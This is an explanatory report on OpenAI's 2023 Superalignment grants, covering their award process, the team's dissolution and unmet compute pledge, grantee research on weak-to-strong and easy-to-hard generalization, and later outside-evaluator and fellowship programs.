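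The arrangement still allows some steering. UK AISI had plenty of influence because it helped shortlisted applicants revise their plans. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences also support the fund. With several companies involved, one company's favorite method is less likely to dominate, but the companies may share an interest in research that lets them keep building AI.

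The 2023 design helped newcomers by letting them talk directly to the people working on OpenAI's models. But OpenAI could have kept the Slack and office hours while letting someone else choose the grant recipients.

### Access for outside evaluators

Independence is most valuable when researchers are studying their own funder or host. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four organizations (Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce) would assess its safety work from inside the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September, after the Hugging Face incident. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the new program offered much less. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed able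 to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

There was already some distrust. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing The New York Times, said in a letter that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the outside audit of the incident and allowed data from only one week. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the program and its choice of partners but said it did not meet Altman's promise.

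Apollo's agreement nevertheless protects unwelcome findings more explicitly than the published terms of the 2023 grants did. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain publicly the limits on its work essential to the arrangement. Superalignment grantees needed such protection less, because most could do their research without OpenAI's confidential information. But a similar promise might have reassured a student hoping for a second year of funding.

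## What became of the grants after the Superalignment team broke up

Applications for the grants closed on 18 February 2024, and OpenAI made the awards in April. In mid-May, Sutskever and Leike left and the company dissolved the Superalignment team. The breakup came too late to change who won, but it could have affected the help grantees got from OpenAI and the chance of a second round.

### Who got the money

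OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 applications, just under 2%. These figures come from two recipients' institutions, in the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago's profile of a grantee, *Research Highlight*, and the University of Virginia's press release, *UVA professor receives OpenAI grant to inform next-generation AI systems* (2024). UK AISI's Alignment Project later funded about 7% of its applicants.

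Even if every applicant had asked for only $100,000, the smallest grant on offer, the requests would have come to $270 million. Demand far exceeded the fund, although a short form that invited beginners must have attracted many weak proposals. The number of applicants also supports the commenter's case against a longer form. A question that took each applicant 20 minutes to answer would have added 900 hours of work in total, nearly all of it done by applicants who received no grant.

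OpenAI had promised answers within four weeks of the deadline, or by 17 March. TTIC dates its award to April, so OpenAI was probably at least two weeks late.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of winners, and its page for the program names none. UK AISI, by contrast, announced all 60 of its first grantees. Kindora lists 14 grants to institutions, totaling $4.93 million. That leaves $5.07 million of the pledge for about 36 other awards, or about $141,000 each, which is close to the $150,000 student fellowship. These figures are consistent with OpenAI spending the full pledge and giving most of the awards to students, but they don't prove it, because one award can appear as two grants. For example, Zhiyuan Li of TTIC and Sanjeev Arora of Princeton won an award jointly, and both institutions are on the list.

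### The breakup and the computing pledge

Leike explained his resignation in posts on X on 17 May. He wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". On the same day Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI would merge the team into its broader research. The company gave the roughly 25 remaining members other jobs.

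Four days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to the computing power OpenAI had pledged. Kahn cited half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work, who said managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One said the shortage had kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

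OpenAI had promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", which could mean 20% in each year, 5% in each year, or very little until the fourth. One source said the team was never told which. According to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a New Yorker investigation later found that the team got 1–2%. If that is right, OpenAI could have kept its promise only by providing nearly all the compute near the end of the four years, but it dissolved the team after ten months.

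Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and Altman returned within days. Another said it had existed from the start. On either account, OpenAI launched the grants while its own alignment team was short of computing power. Kahn also reported that Sutskever had stopped directing the team by December, when OpenAI credited him on the grants page.

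Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and promised "a very tight feedback loop" and "rigorous testing". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would emphasize testing models in development much more than theories about making future ones safe. The grants were mostly for research on future models, so grantees may have lost some of their audience inside the company.

Grantees certainly lost some of their contacts. Aschenbrenner, who wrote on launch day that he was "excited to have made this happen", left OpenAI before the team broke up. Fortune (2024) listed Burns among the researchers who had left by late August. Reporting on the departures does not cover all 18 people credited on the grants page, and some of the reassigned staff could have kept advising grantees. But Burns and Leike were among the people best able to discuss weak-to-strong experiments with newcomers. No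 public record shows whether the Slack workspace and office hours continued without them.

### Work by the grantees

A $200,000 grant to Yu Meng, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, is the best sign that the funding outlasted the team. The university announced the grant on 18 September 2024, four months after the breakup, and said that Meng would "soon undertake" the project. Meng planned to study how models can learn from incomplete or inconsistent labels, how training should change as knowledge changes, and whether AI-generated training data works as well as data from people.

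Li and Arora proposed to work out the theory behind weak-to-strong generalization and use it to design better training methods. Li works mainly on the mathematics of deep learning, so this award fits OpenAI's wish to bring in expertise from outside alignment.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) credited the grants in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, which took a different approach to supervising models that are better than people at a task. In weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor labels hard problems and gets some wrong. Sun and colleagues instead gave their models reliable solutions to easy problems and none to hard ones.

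The researchers used MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty, and treated the top two levels as hard. They trained an evaluator on the easy problems to judge whether each step of a solution was correct. They expected this skill to carry over to harder problems because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. They then used the evaluator to give more weight to the better answers when a model produced many, and to reward a model for good steps during reinforcement learning.

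The smaller of their two models, trained with these rewards, solved 34.0% of 500 test problems, compared with 31.4% for a model of the same size that had learned to imitate solutions from all five levels. The larger model solved 46.0% when it produced 256 answers to each problem and gave the most common one. It solved 52.5% when the evaluator weighted 1,024 answers, though some of that gain may come from the extra answers.

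These scores cover all five levels, and nearly half of the problems in MATH are easy by the paper's definition. But Sun and colleagues found that the evaluator helped most on the hard problems, which is the result that matters for alignment. It supports Leike's idea of training a model on questions people can answer and relying on it for harder ones. Mowshowitz had thought this could work if the training answers were reliably correct, and here they mostly were. The experiment provides less evidence about his main worry, what a model learns from a few wrong answers. The researchers could also check answers to the hard problems against known solutions, which nobody could do for a superhuman system.

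*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang et al., 2024) analyzes when a strong student will correct its teacher's mistakes. Roughly, the student corrects them when it cannot reproduce them without making others. This fits the contrast between random errors, which a student has trouble copying, and systematic ones, which it can learn. Lang and colleagues drew on older research about learning from unreliable labels, much as Burns had hoped people from neighboring areas would.

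*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024), by other researchers, extends this theory to identify which training examples help a strong model surpass the weak model that supervises it. The useful examples contain both a simple pattern that the weak model recognizes and a harder one that only the strong model can learn. The weak model labels the example using the simple pattern, and the strong model learns the harder pattern from that label.

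Grantees also published work that was unflattering to AI companies. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argued that safety training often changes mainly the first few words of a model's answer, which makes the training easier to defeat. Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda both had support from a Superalignment grant, so at least in their case, OpenAI's money did not stop them from criticizing common methods. Panda later won another grant, funded by Open Philanthropy, to make alignment harder to break.

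### How much these papers can show

All three of the papers that credit the grants appeared very close to the awards, and all three had other support.

| Paper | First appeared | Other support acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | March 2024 | Microsoft |
| Lang and colleagues | May 2024 | US National Science Foundation, a graduate fellowship |
| Qi and colleagues | June 2024 | Princeton, the Center for AI Safety, Georgetown |

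Sun and colleagues posted their paper before the April awards. Lang and colleagues posted theirs about a month after the awards, so most of the research must already have been under way. The grants may have paid for revisions, computing or the same people's next projects. But these papers are better evidence that OpenAI chose capable researchers than that its money produced the results, because a funder that picks 50 of 2,700 applicants will probably pick several who would have published anyway.

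The sample is also biased toward success, because searching acknowledgements finds grantees who finished a paper and thanked OpenAI in it, while a failed project may leave no trace. The people and papers described here account for about six of the 50 awards. The search could have found the same six if only one grant in eight had led to anything useful, or if most had gone well but were harder to trace than these.

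OpenAI could assess the grants much better than anyone relying on paper acknowledgements. It asked grantees for quarterly updates, which should reveal some of the failures that don't appear in acknowledgements. It also has the names of the 2,650 unsuccessful applicants, so it could compare the grantees with those who narrowly missed out. There is no public record of such a comparison.

### No second round

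OpenAI had hoped to continue the student fellowship after its first year if it went well. No public record shows that it renewed any fellowship or held a second round of grants, though it could have renewed some fellowships privately. OpenAI had promised only one year of the fellowship and one fund of $10 million, so a lack of renewals does not mean that it withheld money.

The people most likely to have organized another round of grants had left, and OpenAI also disbanded the teams that followed. According to The Next Web, it dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. In February 2026, it dissolved the 16-month-old Mission Alignment team, which the site describes as Superalignment's successor.

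Two months later, OpenAI announced a Safety Fellowship for outside researchers. OpenAI (2026) described it as "a new program" and a pilot, and did not mention the earlier fellowship. The new one lasts less than five months instead of a year but offers closer contact, since fellows have OpenAI mentors and can work alongside one another in Berkeley. They must produce a substantial piece of work, such as a paper or dataset, and get no access to OpenAI's internal systems.

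The subjects have changed too. OpenAI's priorities for the new fellowship include safety evaluation, oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. The list is open-ended, but it omits weak-to-strong generalization and interpretability, two of the three main directions in 2023.

Both backers of the 2023 grants, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences, have continued to fund outside safety research. Each supports UK AISI's Alignment Project. By March 2025, Schmidt Sciences had also chosen 27 projects for its own $10 million program, according to *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (Adams, 2025). Adams presents that program as new, not as a continuation of the one with OpenAI.

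### From a broken pledge to a failed program

Later comments that name the grants come mainly from institutions that received them. TTIC called the process "highly selective", and Virginia called the funding competitive. Both statements are true, but neither is an independent assessment of the program, because each institution was announcing its own award. Critics wrote mostly about the team and its computing resources.

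Some former staff had a financial reason not to say more. Kahn reported that departing employees had to sign agreements under which OpenAI could take back their vested equity if they criticized it. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's equity and was changing the paperwork. Leike criticized OpenAI publicly anyway, though the posts Kahn quotes are about computing and safety culture.

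Kahn wrote that the failure to deliver the computing called into question "whether other public commitments the company makes should be trusted". The grants were another such commitment, made within six months of the computing pledge and on behalf of the same team. Managers who would not give their own researchers enough chips may not have cared much about outside research on the same problem. The grants also brought OpenAI good publicity and cost far less than a fifth of its computing would have. *The Next Web* raised a related concern about the 2026 fellowship, which it said sends researchers to work on safety "at arm's length from the company" without rebuilding OpenAI's internal teams.

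OpenAI could easily break its promise of chips to the Superalignment team and still keep its promise to pay the grants. The team had to compete with OpenAI's products for chips every quarter, under a pledge that nobody had clearly defined, and it had little power to object when managers refused. The grants were sums of money for particular people, many at universities that would notice a missing payment. The nonprofit's tax return records payments to institutions, and Schmidt had contributed his own money.

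The shortage of computing power inside OpenAI may have made the grants more useful. A student with $75,000 for computing did not have to ask OpenAI's managers for chips and could carry on after the team had gone. The grants could keep some smaller projects going, but they could not replace what OpenAI had failed to provide, because $75,000 would not have paid for the large experiments the team wanted to run.

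The broken pledge is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI failed to pay its grantees, and the traceable awards suggest that it did pay them. The pledge gives more reason to doubt that OpenAI provided the parts of the program that depended on its continued interest, such as advice from its researchers, further funding, and staff who would use the grantees' findings.
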